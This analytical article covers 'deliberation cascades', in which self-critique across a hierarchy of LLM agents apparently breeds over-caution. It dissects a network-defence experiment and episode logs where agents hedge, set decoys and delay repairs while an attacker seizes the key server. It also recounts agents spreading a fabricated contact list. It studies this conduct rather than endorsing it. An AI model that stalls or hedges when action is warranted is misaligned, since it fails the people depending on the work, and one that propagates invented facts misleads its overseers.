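# Deliberation cascades in hierarchical LLM agents: how self-critique can spread doubt and over-caution

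## What a deliberation cascade is

A deliberation cascade is a fall in the performance of a team of AI agents when every agent criticises its own work before passing it on. The term dates from May 2026 and applies to hierarchies, in which one agent hands out tasks, reads the results and makes the final decision. The proposed explanation is that agents raise doubts about their own answers, the agents that read these doubts mistake them for real warnings, and the team becomes too cautious to act in time.

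Suppose a small team of agents guards a company's computer network. One of them inspects a server, finds an unfamiliar program that keeps connecting to an outside address, and concludes that someone has probably broken in. Before reporting this, it critiques its conclusion and asks whether the program could be a backup job. It doesn't look anything up to find out, so it reports a possible intrusion that may be a false alarm and deserves further observation. The agent in charge, which can take one action per turn, reads the report and runs its own critique, about the harm of wiping a healthy server. It decides to look again next turn, by which time the intruder has reached a second machine.

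No single step here is plainly wrong. The program might have been a backup job, in which case waiting would have prevented a needless wipe. Over-caution means delaying, hedging or declining to act when acting would have given the better expected result, so one bad outcome after a delay does not prove it. It takes many such cases to tell whether a team waits more often than the harm from delay justifies.

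### Agents, orchestrators and hand-offs

A large language model (LLM) on its own produces an answer and stops. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering post by the AI company Anthropic, defines agents as LLMs that use tools in a loop without a person directing each step. A tool can be a web search, a database query, or a command that changes something, such as restarting a server.

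The usual form of the loop comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. The model writes a thought, chooses an action and receives an observation from the environment. All three are added to the context, the text from which the model works out its next step. Formally, *ReAct* enlarges the set of possible actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, so writing a thought counts as an action. A thought changes nothing in the environment and brings back no observation; it only adds text to the context. That text can help a great deal: in a text-based household game, an agent without thoughts kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a basin that did not contain one. Agents with thoughts beat earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points. But self-critique consists largely of thoughts, so it mostly adds text to the context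 without adding evidence.

For larger jobs, an orchestrator divides the task and delegates the parts to sub-agents, which report back. In Anthropic's research system, the orchestrator gives each sub-agent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover. Early versions used shorter briefs, which caused problems. On a question about the semiconductor shortage, for example, one sub-agent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. With better briefs, the system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test, though multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat. Delegation to sub-agents has since become common, and *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, lists the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the products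 that support it.

Each sub-agent in such a system typically works in its own context and returns only its results, so the orchestrator doesn't see most of what the sub-agent saw. The orchestrator therefore relies on the hand-off, the passing of an output from one agent to the next. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a framework for research tasks, the agent running an investigation hands back a summary, a verdict of resolved or unresolved, and references to the evidence. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, lists structured hand-offs among its controls because free text gives an agent many ways to express a wrong output that looks valid.

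In free text, the sub-agent can write that it suspects a backup job but has not checked. If a strict form has room only for a severity grade and a confidence score, the sub-agent can express that doubt only by lowering the grade or the score, without giving the reason.

A confidence score is useful only to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that statements made with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which examines when a small model should pass a problem to a larger one, emphasizes that raw measures of uncertainty may not be calibrated.

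### Why designers add self-critique

Self-critique is a step in which an agent questions, criticises or revises its own answer without new outside evidence. The standard form comes from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which one model writes a draft, writes feedback on it, and uses the feedback to rewrite it, repeating the cycle if necessary. Performance rose by about 20% on average across the paper's tasks, with almost no gain in mathematics. The method needs extra prompts but no training or second model. A designer who already has a team of agents can easily give each one a critique step, and doing so looks like good practice.

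Bogdanov, Lung and colleagues (2026) named the deliberation cascade in *Context, Reasoning, and Hierarchy*. Their deliberation step consists of three tools, which the agent uses to ask itself a question, submit its reasoning for criticism, and submit an improved version. None of the tools brings in outside information. The critique tool returns the reasoning the agent has just written, along with a request for a "critical assessment". In the reason-and-act loop, this text appears where an observation from the environment normally would.

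Researchers disagree about whether a model can improve an answer in this way. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) separates revision with outside feedback from revision without it, because gains from outside feedback do not show that a model can find its own mistakes. For revision without outside feedback, it reports that some researchers found limited or unstable gains, while others found benefits under particular conditions. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models through language, identifies circularity as the main difficulty, because a critic with the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer will miss the same errors. When an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, internal feedback cannot supply the missing fact. The backup-job question is an example, since answering it requires looking at the server's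 schedule rather than reflecting further.

### The claim and its four links

According to Bogdanov and colleagues, a sub-agent that critiques its own answer introduces "excessive qualifications". The agent reading the answer "cannot distinguish these from genuine warnings about the environment", so caution builds up through the hierarchy. They advise designers either to keep critique in one place or to add a procedure for resolving doubts between agents.

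They use the name in two senses, for the loss of performance and for the process that they believe produces it. It is better kept for the loss. They measured that directly, by comparing the same hierarchy with and without critique in all its agents, whereas the process is an inference about why it happened. A team could also do worse because critique fills the context with text, or because it talks agents out of correct answers. The explanation needs evidence of its own, and it breaks down into four statements that researchers can test one at a time:

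1. Self-critique adds qualifications to an agent's answer.
2. Those qualifications carry little information about whether the answer is right.
3. The consuming agent, the one that bases a decision on the answer, cannot tell them from warnings.
4. The resulting caution adds up from agent to agent.

A fairly simple way to test whether critique adds qualifications is to give one agent the same input with and without the critique step, then compare the reservations and stated confidence in the two answers. Critique might instead leave the answer unchanged, reverse it, or make the agent more confident.

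A qualification is informative if it appears at different rates on correct and mistaken reports. For example, a sub-agent's reports of intrusion might be right 70% of the time, and after a critique it might attach "this may be a false alarm" to 80% of both the correct and the mistaken reports. The phrase then has a likelihood ratio of one, meaning that it appears as often when a problem is real as when there is none. A report with the phrase attached is still right 70% of the time, so an orchestrator would be wrong to lower its confidence to 40% and wait. If the phrase appeared mainly on mistaken reports, the orchestrator would be right to hesitate, and the critique would have been useful. A critique may be informative even without outside evidence, because a second pass may find something in the model's context that it had overlooked.

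The consuming agent may be one that "cannot distinguish" the two because the hand-off has removed every trace of where a doubt came from, so that even a more capable model could not tell. Or the hand-off may include the origin and the model fails to use it. The first problem requires a better hand-off format, while the second requires a model that makes better use of the information, so an experiment has to vary how doubts are labelled as well as the doubts themselves. *SwarmBench* (2026) gives some reason to suspect the model. It tested ten models as orchestrators and found them better at creating and assigning subtasks than at combining the results into a coherent decision. However, its scores cover aggregation in general and do not isolate the handling of doubt.

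This is a claim about teams because it depends on caution adding up across agents. If one over-cautious sub-agent could do all the damage, the hierarchy would only be passing on that agent's fault. Showing that caution accumulates requires comparing critique in one agent with critique in several, which Bogdanov and colleagues leave to future work. It also matters whether the agents' doubts are independent. Gradient Institute points out that agents running on the same model are prone to share blind spots. Such agents may well raise the same stock reservation about the same finding, and an orchestrator that counts it once per agent would count one doubt several times.

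### How it differs from spreading errors and from conformity

The best-known similar failure in teams of agents is the spread of a false statement. Gradient Institute describes a public experiment in which an agent invented a contact list and asked a second agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that the list had existed and had recently become corrupted, and the whole group tried to recover it, even though humans repeatedly told them there had never been a list. A fact-checker could have stopped this at the first message. In a deliberation cascade, the error lies in how much weight the reader gives a statement, and there may be nothing for a fact-checker to catch, because "this may be a false alarm" is true of nearly any finding.

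Conformity is harder to distinguish from a deliberation cascade. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, describes information cascades, in which agents treat the agreement of earlier agents as evidence. Its test for a cascade is whether earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the evidence in the case does. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports 13 experiments on the same tendency, in which agents recommended songs based on their lyrics, and those recommendations affected what later agents saw. The models were generally more prone to herding than a human benchmark. The papers differ on whether capability helps. According to the position paper, the largest models agree almost without exception, but in the herding experiments stronger models were less susceptible.

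A deliberation cascade should push a group towards inaction, whereas conformity can push it in any direction, including towards a mediocre song or a reckless decision. A cascade also doesn't require agents to copy one another, since each can develop its doubts independently. The two will overlap whenever an orchestrator simply adopts a sub-agent's advice to wait. A report that recommends action but hedges heavily would help to tell them apart. An orchestrator that conforms will act on the recommendation, while one that takes the hedges as warnings will hold back.

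In this field, "cascade" also refers to an unrelated cost-saving method, the model cascade, which sends a query to a cheap model first and to an expensive one only if necessary.

### How much rests on the name

Bogdanov and colleagues presented their work at a conference on AI agents on 27 May 2026, and no other study appears to have adopted the term. They tested one three-agent team in one simulated network, with six mostly mid-tier models. All six had worse average results when critique was switched on throughout the team, by margins ranging from negligible to more than threefold. They say nobody had previously studied how critique spreads across a hierarchy, because research on self-correction and on multi-agent systems had gone on separately. Evidence on the four links therefore comes largely from experiments that other people ran for other purposes, many of them on a single model answering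 questions. A link that holds in those conditions may still have played no part in the network-defence teams.

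## The controlled experiment: self-critique added to a team of three agents

The deliberation cascade was one finding of a wider study by Bogdanov and colleagues, who asked which design choices improve a language-model agent enough to justify their cost. They varied what the agent sees, how much it reasons, and whether it works alone or delegates, and tested every choice on the same task, defending a simulated computer network.

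### The defence task

The job comes from CAGE-2, the second in a series of public challenges run on a simulator called CybORG. The series is meant to encourage research on automated defenders that learn by reinforcement, or trial and error over many practice runs (*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, 2023). In CAGE-2, an intruder attacks a manufacturing plant's network (*Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response*, 2024).

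The network has 13 hosts, or computers, in three zones: five user, four enterprise and four operational. The attacker starts at the internet-facing edge, looks for hosts it can reach, breaks into one, moves inward to others, gains administrator rights and finally goes after the most valuable targets, above all one operational server. It follows a fixed script and doesn't react to the defender, though details such as the programs running on each host vary randomly between episodes.

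An episode lasts 30 steps, and the defender takes one action per step. It can monitor the whole network or analyse one host more closely, neither of which carries a penalty or changes anything. It can try to remove malicious software from a host, which may fail. It can restore a host to a clean state, which always works but carries a large penalty and deletes any decoys there. Or it can set up a decoy, a fake service that distracts the attacker.

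At every step, the defender loses points for each compromised host, most heavily for operational machines, and it loses more whenever it restores a host. An episode's score therefore cannot exceed zero, and scores closer to zero are better. For comparison, the best trained defender on the public leaderboard scored −3.47, a simple heuristic −58.83, an agent acting at random −154.06 and an agent that did nothing −218.65. Bogdanov and colleagues count an episode below −150 as a catastrophic failure.

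This environment puts a cautious defender at a disadvantage. Every episode contains an attacker, and every step of delay lets it advance, so the main risk in acting early is an unnecessary restore. The experiment can't show how self-critique would affect a team whose alarms are mostly false, where hesitation would often be right.

The simulator also has faults. *CybORG++* (2024), which offers a repaired version, reports that several of the defender's actions don't work as intended and that its observations sometimes don't show a break-in. Bogdanov and colleagues point readers to the original code. These faults can't by themselves explain a difference between two teams in the same simulator, but unreported break-ins would hurt a team that waits for clear evidence more than one that acts on suspicion.

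### Three agents and three tools

The orchestrator, called the Planner, is the only agent that can act on the network. It has two sub-agents. The Analyst assesses one host at a time by comparing its current and original states. The ActionChooser reads the Planner's description of a threat and suggests up to three actions, ranked by confidence. Neither sub-agent sees the overall state of the network or the history of the episode, so the quality of their advice depends partly on what the Planner tells them.

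An ordinary program, not a language model, tracks the network. It records which hosts have changed and what the defender has done to each, then gives the Planner a short summary and a condensed log of past actions. A new Planner starts at every step with no other memory. But the log includes reasons for earlier actions, so a reason for waiting at step 10 may influence the Planner at step 11.

The agents receive almost no advice about how to defend a network. The Planner and the ActionChooser get a glossary of five actions, with nothing on which hosts matter most or how much harm an intrusion does. The glossary describes restoring a host as carrying a "very high penalty", so an agent critiquing a proposed restore knows that restoring is heavily penalised but has to guess how much harm waiting would do. Both versions of the hierarchy used this glossary, so it can't account for the difference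 between them on its own. It could still have biased the critiques towards inaction, and a prompt that also described the harm from an intrusion might have produced a smaller loss.

The paper describes the sub-agents' advice as non-binding, but the published prompt requires the Planner to copy its final answer word for word from one of the ActionChooser's suggestions. Overly cautious suggestions could therefore restrict the Planner even if it could easily tell a doubt from a warning.

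The three self-critique tools (question, critique and improve) return an agent's own text to it, and the improve tool then prompts it for a final answer. Switching a tool on only makes it available, and the agent decides whether to use it.

### The twelve configurations

Ten of the twelve configurations have a Planner working alone. Six of these vary the Planner's input, from the simulator's raw output to the program's summary, with or without the log. The version with the summary and the log is the plain single agent in later comparisons. The other four add self-critique to this version in stages: first the question tool, then the critique tool, then the improve tool, and finally an instruction to reason step by step.

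The last two configurations are hierarchies. In one, the Planner delegates to the Analyst and the ActionChooser without self-critique, at least according to the main text. In the other, all three agents have all three tools but not the step-by-step instruction. The cascade is the difference between their scores.

Bogdanov and colleagues ran every configuration on six models: Grok, Llama, Devstral, Qwen and two versions of Gemini, called Gemini 3 and Gemini 2.5 in this section. They ran 3,475 episodes across the 72 combinations of model and configuration. Most combinations had 50 episodes, but those with Gemini 3 usually had 25. In the hierarchy without critique, Qwen had 100 episodes and Gemini 2.5 had 75. The runs used 283.9 million tokens.

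Giving the agent the program's summary along with the raw output improved Llama's average score from −214.7 to −51.4. The hierarchy without critique clearly outscored the plain single agent for every model except Llama, where the difference was too small to be conclusive. Gemini 3 reached −16.1, the best average in the study. For most models, self-critique was therefore added to a team that already worked well.

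### The hierarchy with and without critique

The table shows the loss for each model. The differences come from matching episodes one to one between the two hierarchies. The 95% interval gives a range of plausible values for the true difference, and an interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect.

| Model | Score without critique | Score with critique | Matched difference (95% interval) | Catastrophic episodes, without → with | Thousand tokens per episode, without → with |
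|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral | −37.8 | −127.4 | −89.6 (−112.7 to −66.5) | 2% → 44% | 97 → 258 |
| Llama | −69.5 | −108.0 | −38.5 (−67.2 to −9.8) | 14% → 36% | 88 → 158 |
| Grok | −24.0 | −40.4 | −16.4 (−27.9 to −4.9) | 2% → 0% | 142 → 364 |
| Gemini 3 | −16.1 | −23.6 | −7.5 (−11.1 to −3.9) | 0% → 0% | 56 → 105 |
| Qwen | −28.6 | −30.1 | −1.6 (−13.5 to +10.3) | 5% → 4% | 80 → 210 |
| Gemini 2.5 | −183.1 | −186.4 | −0.1 (−22.8 to +22.6) | 79% → 80% | 121 → 271 |

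All six models got worse on average, but the intervals exclude zero only for Devstral, Grok, Gemini 3 and Llama. After a standard correction for making six comparisons, Llama's result becomes borderline, while the other three hold up. For Devstral, Llama and Grok, the intervals are about as wide as they would be for two unrelated sets of episodes, so the findings don't depend on how closely the matched episodes resembled each other.

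The two results are unclear for different reasons. Gemini 2.5 was already failing catastrophically in 79% of episodes without critique, which left it little room to get worse. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that it couldn't reliably produce the structured output the system needs, and they base no positive claim on its result. Qwen performed well in both hierarchies, but its interval allows for an additional loss of up to 13.5 points, nearly half its average loss without critique, so a moderate cascade remains possible.

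If a rise and a fall were equally likely for each model, all six would fall by chance only once in 64 tries. This mildly supports a general tendency, though one of the falls is a tenth of a point. It seems that distributed self-critique clearly harmed three models, probably harmed Llama, and had no measurable effect on the other two.

Critique also harmed the models in different ways. For Devstral and Llama, many more episodes ended in near-total loss of the network. Devstral clearly outscored the simple heuristic without critique but scored not far above random action with it. Grok's average got worse, but its catastrophic episodes did not increase. It had one without critique, which scored −150.8, barely past the threshold, and its worst episode with critique scored −115.9. Gemini 3 had no catastrophic episodes either way, but its worst episode went from −20.5 to −52.7. Even with critique,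 Gemini 3 narrowly beat the best results of Grok and Qwen, which came from the hierarchy without critique, and beat every other model's best result by a wide margin.

These scores don't directly show that a team was over-cautious, because a team loses points both for leaving an intruder alone and for restoring healthy machines. Either could in principle account for Grok's extra 16 points. Determining which would require counts of the agents' actions, which the paper gives only for a pair of Devstral episodes.

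With self-critique, the teams used between 1.8 and 2.7 times as many tokens. Larger increases did not consistently come with larger performance losses. Qwen used 2.6 times as many tokens with almost no loss, while Llama had the smallest increase and the second-largest loss. Bogdanov and colleagues also argue that token use itself does not explain the loss. Grok's hierarchy without critique used about as many tokens as a single Grok agent with all the tools and the step-by-step instruction (roughly 142,000 and 145,000), but the hierarchy scored −24.0 and the single agent −42.9.

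That comparison does not rule out clutter from long stretches of self-critique as a cause of the loss. A hierarchy spreads its text over three agents, each with its own context, so no agent has to read all of it. And Grok's hierarchy with critique used 364,000 tokens, far more than either system in the comparison.

### The same tools in a single agent

The same tools also ran in a single Planner, so the study can show whether self-critique harms a lone agent as much as it harms the hierarchy. If it does, there is no need to explain the loss by what passes between agents. The next table shows how much each stage of critique changed the plain single agent's average score, with gains as positive numbers. The last column repeats the matched difference for the hierarchy.

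| Model | Question tool | Question and critique | All three tools | All three plus step-by-step instruction | Hierarchy, all three tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral | +25.3 | +16.4 | −1.3 | +38.4 | −89.6 |
| Grok | +46.4 | +68.0 | +59.4 | +70.0 | −16.4 |
| Llama | −47.0 | −36.3 | −17.9 | −43.7 | −38.5 |
| Gemini 3 | −48.6 | −14.4 | −12.0 | +22.1 | −7.5 |
| Qwen | −30.8 | −32.1 | −30.9 | +5.9 | −1.6 |
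| Gemini 2.5 | +2.5 | +80.1 | +39.8 | +51.7 | −0.1 |

Self-critique in a single agent helped some models and hurt others. Grok improved at every stage, Llama got worse at every stage, and Devstral went up and down. Grok's gains partly reflect a poor starting point, since the plain single agent was the worst of its twelve configurations. When given the program's summary along with the raw output, Grok scored −47.0 without self-critique, close to its −42.9 with every tool and the extra instruction.

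The question tool may be a cause of the harm. On its own it nearly doubled the losses of both Llama and Gemini 3, and adding the critique and improve tools reversed part of that increase. But the tools were always added in the same order, so the experiment can't show what the critique or improve tools would do without the question tool. The step-by-step instruction produced the best score among the critique stages for four models. It also gave the Planner a procedure to follow, from reviewing the situation to choosing a target, so the gain may come more from guidance than from reflection.

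The column with all three tools is the fairest comparison with the hierarchy, because the tools are identical and neither system has the extra instruction. Devstral provides the best evidence for a problem specific to teams, since the tools made almost no difference to it as a single agent but lowered its result by almost 90 points in the hierarchy. Grok's results also suggest such a problem, because the tools helped it a lot as a single agent but hurt it in the team. A hierarchy that already plays well leaves less for critique to improve, which could explain why Grok's gain disappeared, but not why it became a loss.

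The claim that critique and hierarchy interfere with each other rests mainly on Devstral and Grok, because the other models give less support. Llama lost more points in the hierarchy than alone, but its scores vary so much that the difference may not be real. Gemini 3 lost similar amounts in both settings. Qwen showed the reverse pattern, losing about 31 points with the tools as a single agent and almost none in the hierarchy. Gemini 2.5 gained about 40 points alone and nothing in the hierarchy, where it was failing most of the time anyway.

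Bogdanov and colleagues also compared the hierarchy with critique to each model's best single-agent result using self-critique. The hierarchy was clearly better for Qwen, by 25.4 points (±15.0). It was about level for Grok and Gemini 3, where the intervals include zero. It was worse by 33.0 points for Llama, 57.8 for Gemini 2.5 and 86.5 for Devstral.

This comparison favors the single agent because it uses that agent's best stage, chosen after the results were known. In four of the six cases, that stage included the step-by-step instruction, which the hierarchy lacked. When both setups had the same three tools, Gemini 3 scored −23.6 in the hierarchy and −64.0 alone, so its tie becomes a large advantage for the team. Distributed critique made most of these teams worse, but it didn't always cancel the benefit of having a team.

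### What the comparison cannot separate

The hierarchy with critique differs from the other hierarchy by having all three tools turned on at once in the Planner, the Analyst and the ActionChooser. No configuration has self-critique in the sub-agents alone, or in just one of them.

That leaves at least three possible sources for the loss, which lower scores alone can't distinguish. The Planner's own self-critique may have stopped it from acting, whatever its sub-agents reported. One sub-agent, most likely the ActionChooser because it ranks the actions, may have given bad advice. Or doubts may have built up from agent to agent, as the proposed explanation requires.

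When Devstral's Planner worked alone, it did about equally well with and without the tools, which makes it less likely that the Planner's own critique caused the whole collapse. This doesn't prove it, because a Planner in a team has to choose whom to ask and how to use the replies, and self-critique may interfere with that even if it does no harm to a lone defender. For Llama, the single-agent results make the Planner's own critique a more likely cause, since self-critique seemed to harm the Planner before it had any sub-agents.

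Self-critique could also lower the score without spreading doubt. The improve tool ends with a request for a final answer, which might lead a Planner to stop before consulting the Analyst. Also, if the Planner fails to name a valid action after three retries, a safety rule makes the system monitor the network for that step. Longer exchanges might produce more formatting errors, and any that persisted through all the retries would look like decisions to wait. Bogdanov and colleagues do not report how often this happened. A count for each hierarchy would show whether the problem is serious.

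A more informative experiment would test self-critique in the Planner alone, each sub-agent alone, both sub-agents, and all three agents. If caution accumulates, the loss should grow as more agents critique themselves. If one agent is responsible, the loss should appear only when that agent has self-critique. The experiment could also replace the critique with neutral text of the same length to measure how much of the loss comes from longer contexts.

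### Two descriptions of the baseline

Bogdanov and colleagues also seem to describe the baseline hierarchy inconsistently. In the main text, they describe it as delegation with the critique tools off. In an appendix on the tools, they write that in this hierarchy "only the Planner's deliberation flags are toggled", while the two sub-agents keep theirs off. The ordinary reading is that the Planner did have self-critique in the baseline.

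The difference changes the practical advice. If the main text is right, the experiment compared no self-critique with self-critique in all three agents, so it shows only that adding critique everywhere was harmful. In that case, it did not test the centralised critique that the paper recommends. Moving all the critique to the Planner might remove the loss, or it might leave the whole loss in place if the Planner was the source.

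If the appendix is right, the experiment compared a baseline in which only the Planner critiqued itself with a team in which all three agents did. The results would then directly support the advice to centralise critique, and the harm would come from the sub-agents' self-critique or from its combination with the Planner's. But the paper's claim that hierarchies do best without self-critique would lose its support, because every hierarchy in the study would have used it.

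The main text is more likely to be correct. The abstract, methods and results all describe a hierarchy without the critique tools, and only one passage in the appendix contradicts them. In the baseline episode that the paper describes in detail, the Planner never calls the critique tools, whereas it calls them 11 times in the matching episode with distributed critique. This is consistent with a Planner that lacked the tools, but also with one that had them and didn't use them in that episode.

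Readers can resolve the discrepancy with the study's released archive, which contains the settings for each of the twelve configurations. The Planner's file for the baseline hierarchy shows whether its three switches for critique tools are on. No later version of the paper appears to have corrected the discrepancy, so the advice to centralise is best treated as a proposal that this experiment did not test.

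The same caution applies to their other suggestions, confidence gates and aggregation rules, which they propose as ways to resolve doubts between agents but leave to future work. The ActionChooser already attached confidence labels to its suggestions in both hierarchies, so labels alone were evidently not enough to prevent the loss. A confidence gate would add a rule for how the Planner should use them.

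### Reach, replication and later work

Bogdanov and colleagues limit their claims to adversarial tasks in which an ordinary program can track the state of the environment. They warn that stronger models and other arrangements of agents may behave differently. The results for the two Gemini models don't settle whether a stronger model helps. Gemini 3 performed best in the hierarchy, but its losses still grew by nearly half when critique was added. Gemini 2.5 was much weaker, and its score was already so low that it had almost no room to fall.

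CAGE-2 may also have been in the models' training data. The prompts don't include its name, which reduces the risk of recall but doesn't eliminate it. Prior knowledge would affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between hierarchies, since the same model played in both.

The released materials include the agents' code and the program that runs the experiments, so another group could repeat the comparison without rebuilding the system. The archive omits the original random seeds and the full transcripts, so an exact repeat isn't possible from it alone, though the logs may be available on request. Nobody appears to have published a replication or a direct reply.

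*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026), the closest later study of network defence, does not include self-critique. It uses a different simulator, Cyberwheel, with networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts. A planner chooses which part of the network to defend for the next five steps, and an executor picks the action at each step. The study compares teams with trained controllers in both roles, teams with a language model as planner and a trained controller as executor, and teams with a language model in both roles.

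Replacing only the planner brought limited gains as the networks grew. When Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model, filled both roles, the attacker moved between machines in only about 1% of steps at all three network sizes. Smaller models and some that specialise in security performed less well. These results support the finding that a hierarchy of language models can defend a network without a separate critique step, and they suggest that the quality of lower-level work matters a good deal.

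The executor in Doppalapudi and colleagues' system acts on the network itself, whereas the Analyst and the ActionChooser only advise. The study does not show whether critique at the executor's level does harm. The two Qwen models used an explicit reasoning mode when they served as planners, which resembles centralised deliberation, but the study did not compare them with the same planners with the mode off.

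*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) comes closer in method because it keeps the agents the same and changes a single link of authority between them. However, both versions of its team include a critic, so it measures the effect of who has authority, not of adding critique. It still shows that researchers can isolate one link in a team of agents, and an experiment on selective self-critique would need that kind of control.

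## What recorded runs show, step by step

Bogdanov and colleagues describe in detail two matching episodes that provide the best evidence on whether a team waited too long or did the wrong thing. Both use Devstral, the model that lost the most from distributed self-critique, and start from the same random seed. The team without self-critique scored −13.3, while the team with it scored −211.2, only slightly better than a defender that does nothing for all 30 steps.

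### What the two teams did

| | Without self-critique | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a host | 12 | 1 |
| Remove malicious software | 5 | 0 |
| Set up a decoy | 0 | 13 |
| Monitor the network | 3 | 7 |
| Analyse a host (the remaining steps) | 10 | 9 |
| Planner's calls to the Analyst | 14 | 5 |
| Planner's calls to the self-critique tools | 0 | 11 |
| Messages per consultation of the ActionChooser | 2.0 | 6.6 |
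| First restore | step 4 | step 25 |
| Steps that cost about 13 points | 0 | 16 |

The team with self-critique spent 13 of its 30 steps on decoys and made almost no repairs. Decoys may distract an attacker, but they do nothing for a machine the attacker already controls.

The first team restored hosts 12 times and lost 13.3 points in total, so a restore can't have lost it more than about 1.1 points on average. From step 15, the second team lost about 13 points per step, so one step of delay lost roughly as many points as 12 restores. The agents had no access to this information because their glossary gave no figures and the Planner's prompt template has no place for the running score.

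### From step 7 to step 25

At step 7, both teams detected changes on two machines, User4 in the user zone and Enterprise0 in the enterprise zone. The team without self-critique was already repeating a cycle of detecting, analysing and restoring. When it found a backdoor program and a connection to port 4444, signs that someone was controlling a machine from outside, the ActionChooser recommended a restore with high confidence and the Planner carried it out. The Planner with self-critique generated a question about what the most strategic action would be, then another about whether to set up a decoy or deal with Enterprise0, and it chose decoys.

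The two teams had already diverged before step 7, where Bogdanov and colleagues date the split. The first team had restored machines at steps 4 and 6, while the second had restored none. By step 7 the two Planners were therefore defending slightly different networks, which makes their reasoning less directly comparable than it appears.

By step 14, the first team had made five restores and three removals and had lost 6.3 points. The second had set up eight decoys and had lost 14.2 points. Then the attacker reached the operational server, the most valuable machine on the network, and the second team began losing 13.1 points a step.

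These figures don't quite add up, because a loss of 14.2 points followed by sixteen steps at 13.1 points each would give a final score of about −224, not −211.2. The discrepancy is close to one step's loss, so the 14.2 may already include the first of the 13.1-point steps. If it does, the cautious team had lost only about one point before the server fell, less than the team that was losing points on restores, and caution would have looked like the better policy for half the episode.

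At step 18, the attacker had held the server for several steps, but the Planner was focused on User4, which it had already analysed twice and equipped with decoys. It considered whether to monitor the network or analyse User4 again. In its critique, it noted that other hosts might need attention, and its improved answer was to monitor because that would give a broader view. It then consulted the ActionChooser and described User4's severity as "low".

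The ActionChooser went through its own round of question, critique and improvement. Its critique raised the possibility that a reactive intervention was needed, but the ActionChooser still returned Monitor with high confidence, Analyse with medium and Restore with low. The Planner then monitored without consulting the Analyst.

Step 24 followed the same pattern. User4 had recently been analysed again and had several decoys. This time the ActionChooser gave confidence scores of 0.9 for Monitor, 0.8 for Analyse and 0.7 for Restore, and the Planner chose Monitor. One step later the Analyst reported high severity on User4, citing unusual outbound traffic and unknown processes, and the Planner restored the machine.

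Bogdanov and colleagues call this last deferral a "critical delay", but it probably added very little to the losses. Heavy losses continued until the end of the episode, even after User4 was clean, because the attacker still held the operational server. The team used its only restore on a different machine.

### What the agents could tell each other

The hand-off formats limit which doubts the agents could have passed to one another. The Analyst fills in a form with the host's status, a severity grade, a list of anomalies, suspected outside controllers, a recommended focus (containment, investigation or monitoring) and a rationale of two or three sentences. This gives it plenty of room to write that a finding may be a false alarm.

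The ActionChooser is allowed to return only actions and confidence values, so it can't explain a ranking or indicate that the ranking would change if the Planner had misjudged the threat. A value of 0.9 for Monitor could mean that the host is probably healthy, or that monitoring is a sensible default when the host's state is unknown.

The Planner sends the ActionChooser a target host, a description of the situation, a severity grade and some context. Every suggestion must concern that host, and the Planner must choose its final action from the suggestions. After the Planner named User4 at step 18, it could not choose to restore the operational server unless it consulted the ActionChooser again about that server.

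The Planner's prompt also describes the ActionChooser's suggestions as coming with a justification and based on "recent analysis and action history", but the ActionChooser sends no justification and has only the information the Planner gives it. A Planner that rates a threat as low can therefore get its own assessment back as a confident recommendation that appears to rest on separate evidence.

### Three explanations for the delay

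This episode gives little support to Bogdanov and colleagues' general explanation that the Planner cannot distinguish its sub-agents' qualifications from warnings. The ActionChooser could not send a written qualification, and it reported high confidence in waiting, which is nearly the opposite of a hedged report. At step 18, the Planner had also settled on monitoring before it read any advice.

The Analyst could have sent qualifications, but the Planner called it only five times. Bogdanov and colleagues describe just one of its reports, a plain warning at step 25. That Analyst had all the self-critique tools, and the Planner acted on its warning immediately. The other four reports could contain hedges that persuaded the Planner to wait. Bogdanov and colleagues call "the Analyst's hedge" reasonable but quote no example, so those four rationales are the first place to look for one in the logs.

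The explanation also doesn't fit this task well. In network defence, a warning is normally a reason to act, so a Planner that treated vague doubts as signs of intrusion should have restored more machines, not fewer. The explanation works only if the doubts resembled warnings against acting, such as a warning that restoring a host would destroy its decoys.

Bogdanov and colleagues explain the episode somewhat differently, through what they call "distributed caution bias". Each of the three agents runs its own critique and settles on the conservative option, so the team doesn't intervene until the damage is severe, even though each agent is reasonable on its own. This can happen without any agent misreading another. They add that the team had no way to pass urgency upward, which would have allowed evidence of a serious threat to override local caution.

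The record fits this account better. The Planner chose the passive option at steps 7 and 18, and the ActionChooser ranked it first at steps 18 and 24. But the Analyst did not favor it in its one described report. The account also requires the agents to have reached their conclusions independently, which is doubtful for the Planner and ActionChooser because the Planner had already marked the question "low" when the ActionChooser answered it.

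The other episode suggests that the label can strongly affect the ranking. At step 18 of that episode, the team without self-critique asked about a machine it had just restored, also with severity "low". Its ActionChooser, which had no critique tools, ranked Analyse first, a decoy second and Restore last. The low rating was correct, since every machine was clean. Still, Restore can evidently rank last without any self-critique if the Planner describes the situation as calm.

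The Planner also did not critique itself very often. It called the tools 11 times in the episode, including at least two calls at step 7 and three at step 18, so it used them in at most eight of the 30 steps. Its reluctance to restore lasted much longer. If self-critique caused this reluctance, much of the effect must have come through the ActionChooser, which used the tools about twice per consultation, or through the action log, where the Planner reads its earlier reasons for waiting.

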